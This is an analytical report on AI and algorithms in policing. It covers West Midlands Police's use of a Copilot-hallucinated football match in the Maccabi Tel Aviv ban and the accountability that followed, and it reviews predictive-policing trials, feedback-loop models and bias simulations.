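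The police may also have had an early reason to doubt Copilot's answer. JOE, a news site, quotes Guildford as saying that officers first searched a national system of intelligence reports on earlier matches and found nothing relevant. If Maccabi had visited London less than two years before, the system should probably have held a report.

A call to the Metropolitan Police about the supposed West Ham match would have exposed the error. It could also have led officers to a real match at Chelsea, which Lord Mann attended with 3,000 Maccabi fans. He told MPs that the club had also played at Stoke City and at Dundalk in Ireland, so other forces would have had reports too. Cooke found that West Midlands Police spoke only to the Dutch police, and apparently not to forces abroad that had dealt with Maccabi more recently.

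Confirmation bias could explain this lack of interest. Commanders who found the Amsterdam account convincing had little reason to look for visits that had passed without trouble. The bias fits their acceptance of the false claims about Amsterdam more directly, because those claims supported the recommendation. If Copilot produced some of the claims, accepting them would be selective adherence, but only for people who knew they were reading AI output, since anyone else would have believed they were trusting a colleague.

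The force had a dedicated structure for assessing intelligence, but some of the material in the written report had not passed through it. The intelligence bronze commander, who could have questioned the material, took no part in preparing the report. At a hearing recorded in the Home Affairs Committee's *Football Policing* (2026), the chief inspector distinguished information, which is anything that can inform a decision, from intelligence, which has gone through some form of assessment. That distinction should have applied to the West Ham match, which was not intelligence because it had not been assessed.

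However, sending the report through the proper structure might not have been enough. An intelligence manager had made the search, so colleagues may have assumed that anything from that source was reliable. The match then appeared in an email, a plan, a briefing and a report, which could make it look well established even though every mention went back to one search. Somebody had to ask where the sentence about the match came from to catch the error.

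The safety group did little to challenge the police. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards, although official accounts of the Amsterdam disorder were public. The chair asked the police for a clearer rationale and later for a written report, and each time they sent a stronger case that contained more errors. Asking the Dutch police or the Football Policing Unit would have been a better test.

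The police also consulted too few people who might have disagreed. They spoke to the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity, but did not speak to representatives of Birmingham's Jewish community until after they had recommended the ban. The charity's representative had warned them that he did not speak for local people. Local Jewish representatives might have challenged the view that the fans were uniquely dangerous, though they probably could not have corrected every detail about Amsterdam.

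The commanders had plenty of time, unlike a Patriot crew or an emergency dispatcher. They held four gold meetings between 17 September and 17 October, and the force had the supposed match on file throughout.

### Two denials and a correction

Lord Mann told MPs on 1 December 2025 that the match was fictitious. At the same hearing, Guildford attributed the error to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told MPs, "We do not use AI," and said that officers had "basically Googled" Maccabi's last visit. When the committee's chair asked whether he meant Google's AI function, he replied that he had been told it was just a Google search.

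Guildford had also told the inspectors that the force did not use AI to prepare the report, but another interviewee told them that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford says he learned of the Copilot search on 9 January. He wrote to the committee three days later to correct his evidence and apologise.

The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it. But it understood that by 6 January people in the force had disclosed the use of AI, and it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He had more than a month between the hearings to find out who had made the search and how.

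His mistake also shows how hard generated text can be to trace. A gunshot alert or a VioGén score comes from a known system that keeps a record, but Copilot's answer became a sentence in an email, and a later reader could not have known from the sentence that AI had produced it. Employees who use a tool without permission also have a reason to keep quiet about it. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody initially disclosed it to Guildford or the assistant chief constable who gave evidence with him.

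The force kept poor records, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch commanders had said on 1 October. Accounts differed and the original notes were gone. It is therefore hard to tell who was responsible for some of the claims about Amsterdam, because a Dutch officer may have said something wrong, a British officer may have misunderstood it, or Copilot may have made it up.

### Who has answered for the report

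On the day Cooke's letter appeared, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the House of Commons that she had no confidence in Guildford (Parallel Parliament, *West Midlands Police Debate*, 2026). He had retired by 19 January. *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (Wood, 2026) reports that he left with almost £60,000.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious misconduct by police in England and Wales, opened an investigation on 19 January. The IOPC (2026) said that West Midlands Police had referred a senior officer and a staff member to it that day over the use of AI. It soon extended the investigation to Guildford, who had already retired.

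By 26 August, investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. The IOPC announced that it had found indications of possible gross misconduct by three people:

- **Guildford** may have failed to ensure that the report received proper scrutiny.
- **A senior officer** who played a lead role in compiling it allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate.
- **A staff member** allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing afterwards to keep it out of briefings.

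Two other senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. None of these allegations is proven, and the IOPC stresses that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

The investigation covers both the person who allegedly made the searches and the people who should have checked the result. This is fairer than blaming only the employee who used Copilot. That employee may have introduced the invented match, but senior officers endorsed the report, and most of its listed errors have no known connection to AI.

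Responsibility for the ban itself is less clear. The police recommended it but said the decision belonged to the safety group. The region's elected police and crime commissioner also placed "accountability and liability" with the group. But in April the government told the Home Affairs Committee that such groups take no binding decisions and that local authorities are responsible for safety at sports grounds, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). The group had sent its advice to Aston Villa, which controlled the tickets. Everyone involved could therefore say someone else was responsible, although the committee concluded that the police had been the main driver of the ban.

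### Declaring the use of AI

The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report recommends new national guidance on AI in intelligence work and robust quality checks, set up by chief constables, for any intelligence or risk assessment produced with AI. It also recommends that members of safety groups declare when they have used AI and that a human always verify the output. West Midlands Police has said it now bars the use of AI in similar intelligence work.

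A ban on AI is unlikely to be enough, since the use of Copilot was apparently already unauthorised. A ban may even make staff less willing to admit using AI. Ordinary search engines now display AI answers too, so staff who think they have only searched the web may break the ban without noticing.

A declaration of AI use would help more, because the next reader would know to be suspicious. But it depends on honesty, and if a rule required a human to verify the text, people could easily end up signing without checking. Several people in Birmingham read the sentence about West Ham without checking it. A stricter rule would require a source for every factual claim, such as a match report or a named Dutch officer, and require a second person to check a sample of those sources. This would work even if nobody admitted using AI, and it would also have caught many of the human exaggerations.

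In October 2026, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported that the IOPC was investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct. The detective allegedly used Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. To challenge that use of AI, a defendant would need to know about it.

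## Crime predictions and patrol decisions in Los Angeles, Shreveport, Chicago and Plainfield

Predictive policing software estimates where crime is likely or who is likely to be involved in it. Police decide how to respond before anyone can check whether a prediction is correct. In Los Angeles, software predicted about twice as many crimes as human analysts did, but the evidence that it prevented more crime is weak. Commanders in Shreveport and Chicago received predictions with little direction on how to use them, and researchers found no overall benefit to public safety. In Plainfield, New Jersey, fewer than one prediction in 200 matched a reported crime.

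### From a crime report to a patrol car

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how crime predictions reached patrol officers in Los Angeles. The police records system sent the time, place and type of each new burglary, car theft and theft from a vehicle to the prediction software's servers. At 4 a.m. every day, the software used the past year's crimes to rank squares of 150 by 150 metres, roughly the size of a city block. It then mapped the top 20 squares for each shift.

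Before the shift, a patrol commander logged on and printed the map, which officers received at roll call. They were told to "get in the box" whenever they had time and to use their own judgement once there. They logged when they entered and left each box, and stayed for about 20 minutes on average.

Nobody in this process had to approve a prediction the way a detective approves a face match. Officers could ignore a box, but they had little chance to learn whether the prediction was right. If they found a quiet street, the prediction might have been wrong, the burglar might have come later, or the patrol car might have scared him off.

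The same problem makes these programmes hard to evaluate. If crime does not fall, the predictions may have been poor, the police may not have acted on them, or they may have acted in a way that does not prevent crime. A police force needs to know which, because better software will not help if commanders do not use the maps.

### Software against analysts

The Los Angeles trial covered 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013 in three police divisions. Each day, the software and a crime analyst separately chose boxes, and a random draw decided which map officers would use. The two kinds of map looked identical, and neither commanders nor officers knew that there were two. The researchers also compared predictions in Kent, England, but did not give them to patrols.

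| Share of crimes that fell inside the boxes | Software | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest Los Angeles, on days when officers did not have that map | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| All three Los Angeles divisions, on days when officers had that map | 4.2% | 2.2% |

Randomly placed boxes in Southwest would have contained about 1% of the crimes. The software was clearly better than the analysts, who spent up to two hours a day on their maps in Los Angeles and up to four in Kent. But about 95% of the targeted crimes in Los Angeles happened outside its boxes, so a commander who sent every free car to the boxes would have left most crime scenes unpatrolled.

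The Los Angeles analysts tended to put boxes where crimes had just happened. In Southwest, only 27% of an analyst's boxes were still on the map the next day, compared with 97% of the software's. After a month, 62% of the software's boxes were still there. Much of the software's advantage may therefore have come from finding blocks with persistent crime. It beat simple maps of crime from the previous three or seven days, but the trial did not include a map of the previous year's crime, which might have found many of the same blocks at almost no cost.

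### The 7.4% fall in crime

Mohler and colleagues also report that patrols using the software's maps reduced crime by 7.4%. This figure comes from a statistical model that compares average patrol time in the software's boxes with no patrol time in them. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department register of programme evaluations, wrongly describes it as a reduction compared with patrols based on the analysts' maps.

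The model estimated that 1,000 minutes of patrol prevented about one crime in the software's boxes and about half that in the analysts' boxes, though the analysts' estimate was not statistically significant. The difference between the two estimates is smaller than its margin of error, judging by the paper's standard errors, so the trial does not establish that the software's maps prevented more crime than the analysts' maps.

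Officers went to the boxes when they were free, so the random draw also did not determine how long they spent there. They probably had less free time on days with more crime, which alone could make it look as if patrols reduced crime.

A reduction as large as 7.4% would also require patrols to prevent crimes outside the boxes. In Southwest, the software's boxes contained only 4.7% of crimes when officers did not have its map, and 3.9% when they did. Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees a patrol may avoid committing crimes for hours, which is plausible but was not directly observed.

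A simpler comparison uses the total crimes recorded on days with each map. In Foothill, police recorded about 5.6 of the targeted crimes a day with either map. In North Hollywood, they recorded 8.7 a day with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. The published totals for Southwest leave out some shifts, so they cannot be compared fairly. The trial was too small for this comparison to detect a difference of a few per cent, so the software may still have had a small benefit.

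Five of the paper's seven authors held stock in PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions, and two of those five had co-founded it. The other two authors worked for the police forces in Los Angeles and Kent. The stockholdings are a good reason to want the randomised trial repeated by researchers with no financial interest in the product. They do not invalidate the trial, especially as the paper gives enough detail for others to question the result.

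### Two commands in Shreveport

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own prediction model and tested it in a randomised trial from June to December 2012. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood of RAND, an American research institute, assessed the trial in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). Three districts received money for overtime patrols and maps of blocks where the model predicted property crime in the coming month. Three similar districts also ran overtime patrols but chose places where crimes had recently clustered.

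The model overestimated the risk on individual blocks. A red block was supposed to have at least a 60% chance of a property crime within a month, but in the department's test on earlier data, only 25% of high-risk blocks had one. The figure rose to 68% when analysts also counted crimes within 400 feet of those blocks.

The monthly meetings where commanders were supposed to agree on tactics never took place. The project team was not allowed to tell commanders how to use the maps, and the two commands in charge of the three districts used them very differently.

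| | Command 1 (two districts) | Command 2 (one district) |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | Two officers per car, who did not answer routine calls | One officer per car, who also answered calls |
| Main targets | Suspicious people and minor offenders, especially those with serious records | Drugs and truancy |
| Choice of blocks | A lieutenant and an analyst, often together | A lieutenant, with tactics left to officers |
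| Officer hours | 4,062 | 1,172 |

Officers' time on the patrols also fell, from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months to about 400 a month after that. Command 1 was short-staffed because of holidays, illness and injury. In Command 2, officers preferred other overtime work, partly because few of the available cars had air conditioning in the summer heat. Some officers also came to feel that driving to another block to ask questions was a waste of time.

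Others doubted that they learned anything new from the maps. During a ride-along with RAND's researchers, officers in Command 1 looked at a new map and said they already knew where the hot spots were. The predictions changed so little that analysts ran the model only once a month. At the officers' request, the analysts later added daily information such as recent crimes and suspicious activity. Officers found this useful, but it came from ordinary police records and needed no prediction.

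Over the seven months, districts with the predictions had an average of about 40 fewer property crimes than in the same months of 2011, and districts without them had 24 fewer. The difference was not statistically significant. With only six districts, the trial could reliably detect only a fall in crime of about 30% or more.

During the first four months, Command 1's districts had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts, while Command 2's district showed no significant change. Command 1's greater effort may not explain the difference, because its advantage was just as large in September, after its patrol hours had fallen by more than half. RAND also notes that crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by similar amounts in earlier years, so the early success may have been chance.

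### A list of likely victims in Chicago

In March 2013, Chicago police gave district commanders the Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people predicted to be at high risk of being killed. Software calculated the risk from arrest records. A person's score rose if police had arrested them with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with someone who had been arrested with that victim. Headquarters staff then adjusted the list, so the people on it were not exactly those with the 426 highest scores.

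Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, found that Chicago commanders received no specific guidance on how to use the list of names. Commanders were supposed to answer for their use of the list at regular performance meetings, but 33 of the 48 presentations the researchers observed did not mention it. In another six, someone acknowledged the list but did not discuss it. In the remaining nine, senior officers gave advice, and some of it was to find ways to detain the listed people for longer, although the software had identified them as potential victims.

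Most districts just told officers to contact people on the list, by visiting them at home or when they happened to see them. One district sent a commander and a charity representative to warn people of the danger and offer services.

The researchers compared people on the list with unlisted people matched on age, criminal record, social connections and other factors. Over the following year, listed people were more likely to have contact with the police but no less likely to be shot or killed. Homicides in the city were already falling before the list appeared, and the list did not speed up the decline.

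Listed people were 2.88 times as likely as people in the matched group to be arrested for a shooting, but this estimate rests on only nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group. The police department told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects, although the list was meant to protect potential victims. This may have helped solve shootings, but a name from the software, like a match from a face search, is only a lead.

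The predictions could not have changed the city's homicide rate much even with an excellent plan. Of Chicago's 405 homicide victims that year, three were on the list. Only 0.7% of the listed people were killed, though that rate was far above the average resident's. Saunders and colleagues report that a later version did better. According to its developers, 29% of its top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that figure includes arrests, it may be higher because police tended to look for suspects on the list.

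### Fewer than 100 matches in Plainfield

Plainfield's police bought crime predictions from PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. For The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), Sankin and Mattu compared 23,631 of these predictions, from February to December 2018, with crimes that people later reported. Each prediction was for one type of crime in one place. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type.

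The company maintains that patrols make crime less likely in the places it predicts, so a successful prediction could be counted as wrong. The reporters therefore excluded every place that officers had visited. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that only Plainfield provided enough patrol data to do this. One other jurisdiction shared two days of data, and the rest said they had none or that it was not public. A department without such records cannot find out whether its officers follow the predictions or whether following them helps.

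Plainfield's success rate of below 0.5% is hard to judge without a comparison. In the Southwest Los Angeles test, the software correctly predicted 46 crimes over 117 days with 40 boxes a day, or about one crime for every 100 boxes. This was more than twice as many as the analyst predicted. Serious crime is so rare on a given block during a given shift that nearly all predictions will be wrong even if the ranking is useful. Plainfield's rate was lower than the one in Los Angeles, but each of its predictions named a single type of crime, while a Los Angeles box counted as correct if any of three types occurred. The reporters' method may also have understated the software's accuracy if officers visited the most dangerous places and left the weaker predictions in the sample.

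The low rate still matters for how officers behave. Driving through a block does little harm if nothing happens there, but stopping a pedestrian because software marked the block would be unjustified when more than 99 in 100 predictions are wrong.

Officers in Elgin, Illinois, also had doubts. In a 2019 thesis quoted by The Markup, the city's police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote that her officers "routinely question the prediction method" and thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. When the department raised these concerns, the company warned that its software might not be very effective in places with little crime. The Los Angeles results suggest that people can overrate their own forecasts, but that trial tested analysts, not patrol officers.

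### What each study can rule out

| Study | Quality of the predictions | Use by the police | Effect of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Better than analysts' predictions | Officers spent similar amounts of time in both kinds of box | Uncertain |
| Shreveport | Uncertain | Uneven, and much lower after three months | Uncertain |
| Chicago | Missed almost all homicide victims | Little attention from commanders, but more police contact | No sign that contact protected people |
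| Plainfield | Very few matches, with no comparison | Not measured | Not measured |

Only the Los Angeles trial can largely rule out the possibility that a weak result came from police ignoring the predictions. It did this partly by hiding the source of the maps, so it cannot show how officers would treat a map they knew came from software. Plainfield's data test only the predictions, because the reporters deliberately left out the places where police had acted.

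The Shreveport trial's results do not rule out any of the three explanations, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. The comparison districts ran patrols too, so the results do not show that extra patrols are useless. Mohler and colleagues cite an experiment in Philadelphia in which officers patrolled fixed hot spots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and crime there was 23% lower than in similar places without the patrols. Sending officers to the right places can clearly work if they stay long enough, but it is less clear that a department needs predictive software to find those places.

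The Chicago police did act on the list, but mostly by contacting the people on it. The study gives no reason to expect much from police visits. It cannot show whether jobs, treatment or help with moving away would have protected the people on the list, because few of them appear to have received such offers.

RAND recommends that future trials give both groups the same tactics and the same number of patrol hours, so that only the source of the hot spots differs. Such a trial would separate the effect of the predictions from that of the patrols, which the Shreveport trial could not do.

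### How the programmes ended

All four programmes ended. Shreveport's trial finished in December 2012, after the department used leftover grant money to extend it by a month. RAND judged that preparing maps by hand and acting on them took too much work to sustain for more than about six months.

Chicago's police stopped using their list in November 2019. The city's Inspector General reported two months later that the risk scores had been unreliable and that officers had not been properly trained to use them. In Los Angeles, police chief Michel Moore ended the use of PredPol in April 2020, citing the financial pressure of the pandemic. Plainfield also gave up its subscription. A police captain, David Guarino, told The Markup that he did not think the department had used the software often, if at all.

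These programs ended with little settled about who was responsible. A chief who cancels a contract to save money does not have to say whether the predictions worked or, if they did not, who should have noticed. In Shreveport, nobody in the project had the authority to make commanders follow the plan. Chicago had left that responsibility to its performance meetings, where the list was mostly ignored.

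Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which provides the ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, took over parts of its business. SoundThinking can therefore offer a police department both gunshot alerts and advice on where to patrol.

### Predictions in 2025 and 2026

Police have not abandoned predictive policing. In August 2025, the British government announced plans for a map of England and Wales that would use AI to predict where crime is likely to happen, and said it wanted the map working by 2030. In the United States, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) calls predictive policing one of the most debated and most frequently misunderstood police strategies. The review notes that crime is not randomly distributed, which is a sound argument for concentrating patrols, but a simple map of past crimes may guide them just as well.

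Some current systems again make predictions about individuals, although the European Union now bans some such predictions. In September 2026, Techdirt described a 404 Media investigation that found the US Border Patrol runs predictive policing units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass intelligence to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

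A local officer in this position knows less than one who receives a map of burglaries. The officer probably cannot examine the financial data or judge why the analysis picked out this driver, and can independently check only what is visible at the roadside. If the search finds drugs or cash, the stop will look like a success. To judge the predictions, the Border Patrol would also have to count the stops that turned up nothing and compare the results with ordinary traffic stops on the same roads.

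## How predictions reshape the data they learn from

When patrols add incidents to the records used to make the next day's map, they can create a feedback loop that sends police back to the same neighbourhoods. Researchers have proved that such loops arise in simple mathematical models and have reproduced them in simulations of Oakland and Baltimore. They have much less data from working systems, where patrols also seem to prevent some crimes that would otherwise enter the records.

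### Two neighbourhoods and one officer

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. A police force has one officer to cover two neighbourhoods, A and B. Red balls in the urn represent recorded incidents in A, and black balls represent those in B. Every morning the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers an incident, the force adds another ball of the same colour. Crimes in the other neighbourhood that day add no balls to the urn.

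Suppose crime is equally common in both places, but the urn starts with 30 red balls and 10 black ones because police used to patrol A more. The officer goes to A three days out of four, so makes about three quarters of the discoveries there. On average, A's share of patrols stays at 75% forever, although half the crime is in B. In any single run, A's share drifts to a final value that depends on early luck and the starting balls. Collecting more data this way never corrects the original mistake.

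Now suppose that crime rates differ slightly, so that the officer discovers an incident on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols then tends towards 100%. If the urn contains *m* red and *n* black balls, then

chance that the next new ball is red = 0.10*m* / (0.10*m* + 0.11*n*).

With equal numbers of balls, the chance that the next new ball is A's is 47.6%, which is A's true share of the crime. But once B has more balls, the officer goes there more often, and these extra patrols add to the effect of B's higher crime rate, making the next new ball even more likely to be black.

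The proof describes the very long run. At these rates, the number of red balls grows roughly in line with the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. From an equal start, the number of black balls would have to grow about a hundred-billion-fold before B received ten patrols for every one in A. A real city would stay for decades near the split produced by its old records and early luck. The loop can move faster if crime rates differ more or if the system discards old incidents.

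The force's aim also determines whether it is wrong to send every patrol to B. Ensign and colleagues want each area to receive patrols in proportion to its crime. A force that only wanted to discover as many incidents as possible should choose B every day, but A's residents would then have no patrols despite having almost as much crime as B's.

### What PredPol's formula leaves out

PredPol, the software used in Plainfield and developed by researchers from the Los Angeles trial, borrows its formula from the study of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the rate of incidents in a box *r* at time *t* as

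λ*ᵣ*(*t*) = μ*ᵣ* + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)).

The first term, μ*ᵣ*, is the box's long-term background rate. The sum includes every earlier incident in the box, each at its time *tᵢ*, because a burglary often leads to others nearby. θ is the average number of further incidents each incident sets off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. With invented values of θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day, a new incident adds 0.02 expected incidents a day at first and about half that after a week.

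The formula contains no information about race, which the company has presented as a safeguard against civil rights violations, according to The Markup (2021). But it also leaves out how long officers spent in the box, whether an officer found each incident or a resident reported it, and any crime that nobody recorded. A box can score highly because it has more crime or because police looked harder there.

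The comparison with earthquakes fails here. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites the objection that for earthquakes "you have seismographs everywhere". A seismograph records a tremor even if nobody expected it, while officers can discover incidents only in the places they go.

### Adding reports from the public

PredPol has said that it does not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. Most of its data therefore come from victims, who can report a burglary wherever the patrol car is. Ensign and colleagues added such reports to their urn model. In this version, reports arrive from both neighbourhoods every day, but the officer discovers crimes only in the neighbourhood he or she visits.

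Let *a* and *b* be the crime rates in A and B, and *d* the weight that the system gives to discovered incidents, which leaves 1 − *d* for reported ones. If both kinds of incident reflect the true crime rates, A's long-run share of patrols is

*x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − *s*κ].

Here *s* is A's true share of crime, *a*/(*a* + *b*), and κ measures how strongly the reports hold back the loop:

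κ = (1 − *d*)(*a* + *b*) / (*d*(*b* − *a*)).

With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, κ is (0.5 × 0.21) / (0.5 × 0.01), or 21. A's share of patrols is then 11 − √(121 − 10), or 46.4%.

| Weight of discovered incidents | κ | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 47.6% (its true share of crime) |
| 50% | 21 | 46.4% |
| 90% | 2.33 | 37.6% |
| 99% | 0.21 | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

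Reports cannot entirely remove the distortion, as Ensign and colleagues stress. At equal weights the remaining error is little more than one percentage point, but it grows when the neighbourhoods' crime rates differ more, which is also when a prediction is most useful. With crime rates of 10% and 20%, equal weights would give A 26.8% of patrols when it has 33.3% of the crime.

Which row is most realistic probably depends on the type of crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in which victims and witnesses reported around 80% of the crimes that reached the police, while officers at the scene reported about 6%. If discoveries had a weight of 6%, A would receive 47.5% of patrols, almost exactly its true share. Drug possession and traffic offences probably belong near the bottom of the table, because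 they rarely have a victim who calls the police.

### Correcting the data

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that changes the data and leaves the prediction formula alone. After each discovery, the force draws a second ball and records the incident only if that ball is the other colour. If 90% of patrols go to A, the force keeps 10% of the incidents it discovers there and 90% of those it discovers in B:

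- **A:** 0.9 × 0.1 × *a* = 0.09*a*
- **B:** 0.1 × 0.9 × *b* = 0.09*b*

The extra visits cancel out, and new balls enter the urn in proportion to the crime rates. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, A would end up with 47.6% of patrols. A police force that did not want to discard real incidents could keep them all and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled places, as survey statisticians do with people who were more likely to be sampled.

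The researchers tested the correction on a version of PredPol, using data on drug crime in Oakland. The share of patrols varied widely between simulated runs until they applied the correction, after which it fluctuated around the correct value, though the results were still noisy.

The correction depends on assumptions that a real force may not meet. In the model, the officer's destination is random, so both neighbourhoods always receive some visits. A force using PredPol instead sends officers to the highest-scoring boxes. A box that never scores high enough to be visited produces no discoveries, so the correction has nothing to give extra weight to.

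The correction also assumes that officers on patrol notice and record the same share of crime everywhere. It adjusts for how often police visit a neighbourhood, but not for how hard they look for crime there. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but officers on patrol record 80% of it in the first and 40% in the second because they stop more people in the first. The corrected urn would give the first neighbourhood two thirds of the patrols.

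The model does not account for the possibility that patrols prevent crime, and it assumes that the public's reports are reliable. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if reporting rates differ between areas.

### Drug crime in Oakland

*Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), describes the best-known study of biased predictions. In that 2016 study, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime. They then compared the places it flagged with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on census data and a national health survey.

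The estimate suggested that people used drugs throughout the city. But police records were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where there were 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). The algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods with large minority populations. Isaac's *Human in the Loop* (2018) reports that Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents.

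So far, this is inherited bias, because the software only repeated a pattern already in the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols had a 20% chance of discovering extra crime in the boxes the algorithm chose. The algorithm then rated it increasingly likely that crime was concentrated in those boxes. Since the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what happens if patrols add to the records, but not how much Oakland's patrols actually added.

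Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac reply that they chose drug crime because they could compare police records with the health survey, and that any unevenly recorded crime would cause the same problem. They are right about the principle, but the problem could be much smaller for burglary, which is much closer to the best case in the urn model, while drug crime is close to the worst.

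Another objection was that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum and Isaac answer that roughly 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events. The feedback result does not depend on where people use drugs, because the algorithm would raise its crime predictions wherever patrols added incidents to the data.

### Crimes that victims do not report in Bogotá

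Using only victims' reports would remove incidents discovered by police from the data, but would not necessarily remove the bias. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova tested this with a simulation of Bogotá in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021). The city's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents, asking whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In 2014, the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across 19 districts.

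The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, then removed the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest and had it choose 50 hot spots a day, each covering one square kilometre.

| District | Victims who report | Predicted hot spots, as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 13% | 20.4% |
| Kennedy | 28% | 126.1% |

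If Usaquén and Kennedy each had 1,000 crimes, the police would learn of 130 in Usaquén and 280 in Kennedy. The model would rate Kennedy as more than twice as dangerous. A simple moving average of past crime produced similar errors, so replacing PredPol's formula with an ordinary crime map would not have helped.

Usaquén, one of the wealthiest districts in Bogotá, was among the districts that lost patrols. Akpinar and colleagues found no simple link between the errors and a district's wealth, and they warn that the pattern could be different elsewhere.

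Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the true number. The model still often chose the wrong places within a district, because a single rate for the whole district cannot show which streets have the most unreported crime.

The study did not simulate patrols changing the data, so it shows bias but not a feedback loop. Other research suggests that crime reports can become part of such a loop. Isaac cites a study of American cities by Levitt in which a 10% increase in police officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household theft. People may also stop calling the police. Isaac cites an estimate by Desmond and colleagues that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. A map based on calls could then make those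 neighbourhoods look safer because residents had lost trust in the police.

### Baltimore and the older way of finding hot spots

A police force that gives up predictive software will usually fall back on maps of past crime, which can create a feedback loop too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's formula with two versions of hot-spot policing in Baltimore, one using the past month's crimes and the other about a year's. The researchers simulated 300 days in eight settings, with either 40 or 400 officers, with or without reports from the public, and with records of either all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

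PredPol's formula was the most accurate in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average share of police in five settings, and the smallest gap in police relative to crime in six. But its results became less equal over time more often than those of the alternatives.

| Settings, out of eight, in which inequality grew | PredPol | Hot spots, past month | Hot spots, longer history |
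|---|---|---|---|
| Police numbers across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Inequality also grew faster with PredPol on most measures. Software that does better in a trial of a few weeks might therefore do worse after several years, though the simulation was too short to show this.

Whether the bias fell on Black or White neighbourhoods depended on the crime data used. When the simulation used only aggravated assaults, nearly all the neighbourhoods most often over-policed relative to their crime were Black. When it used all crimes, PredPol's formula over-policed mostly White neighbourhoods, such as Canton and Mount Vernon. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. In these simulations, the systems did not always shift patrols towards Black areas, but the feedback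 loop could still do harm.

The simulation probably exaggerated how quickly a loop develops. It gave every officer in a neighbourhood a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers would detect 75% and three would detect 87.5%. Real patrols rarely come across a burglary in progress. The researchers also treated police records as a complete list of Baltimore's crimes, used one reporting rate for the whole city and assumed that patrols did not deter anyone.

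### What researchers have measured in working systems

The Los Angeles trial provides evidence about real arrests. Each day, officers were randomly assigned either the software's map or an analyst's. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days with the software's map and days with the analyst's. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

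Arrests inside the marked boxes roughly doubled when officers used the software's map. The boxes also contained more crime, and the arrest rate per crime was similar or lower. In the Foothill division, it fell from 14.9% to 8.5%.

These results are some evidence that the software's map does not make officers arrest a larger share of Black and Latino people than an analyst's map does. But both maps could share a bias, since the software and the analysts relied on the same department's records. The trial also did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

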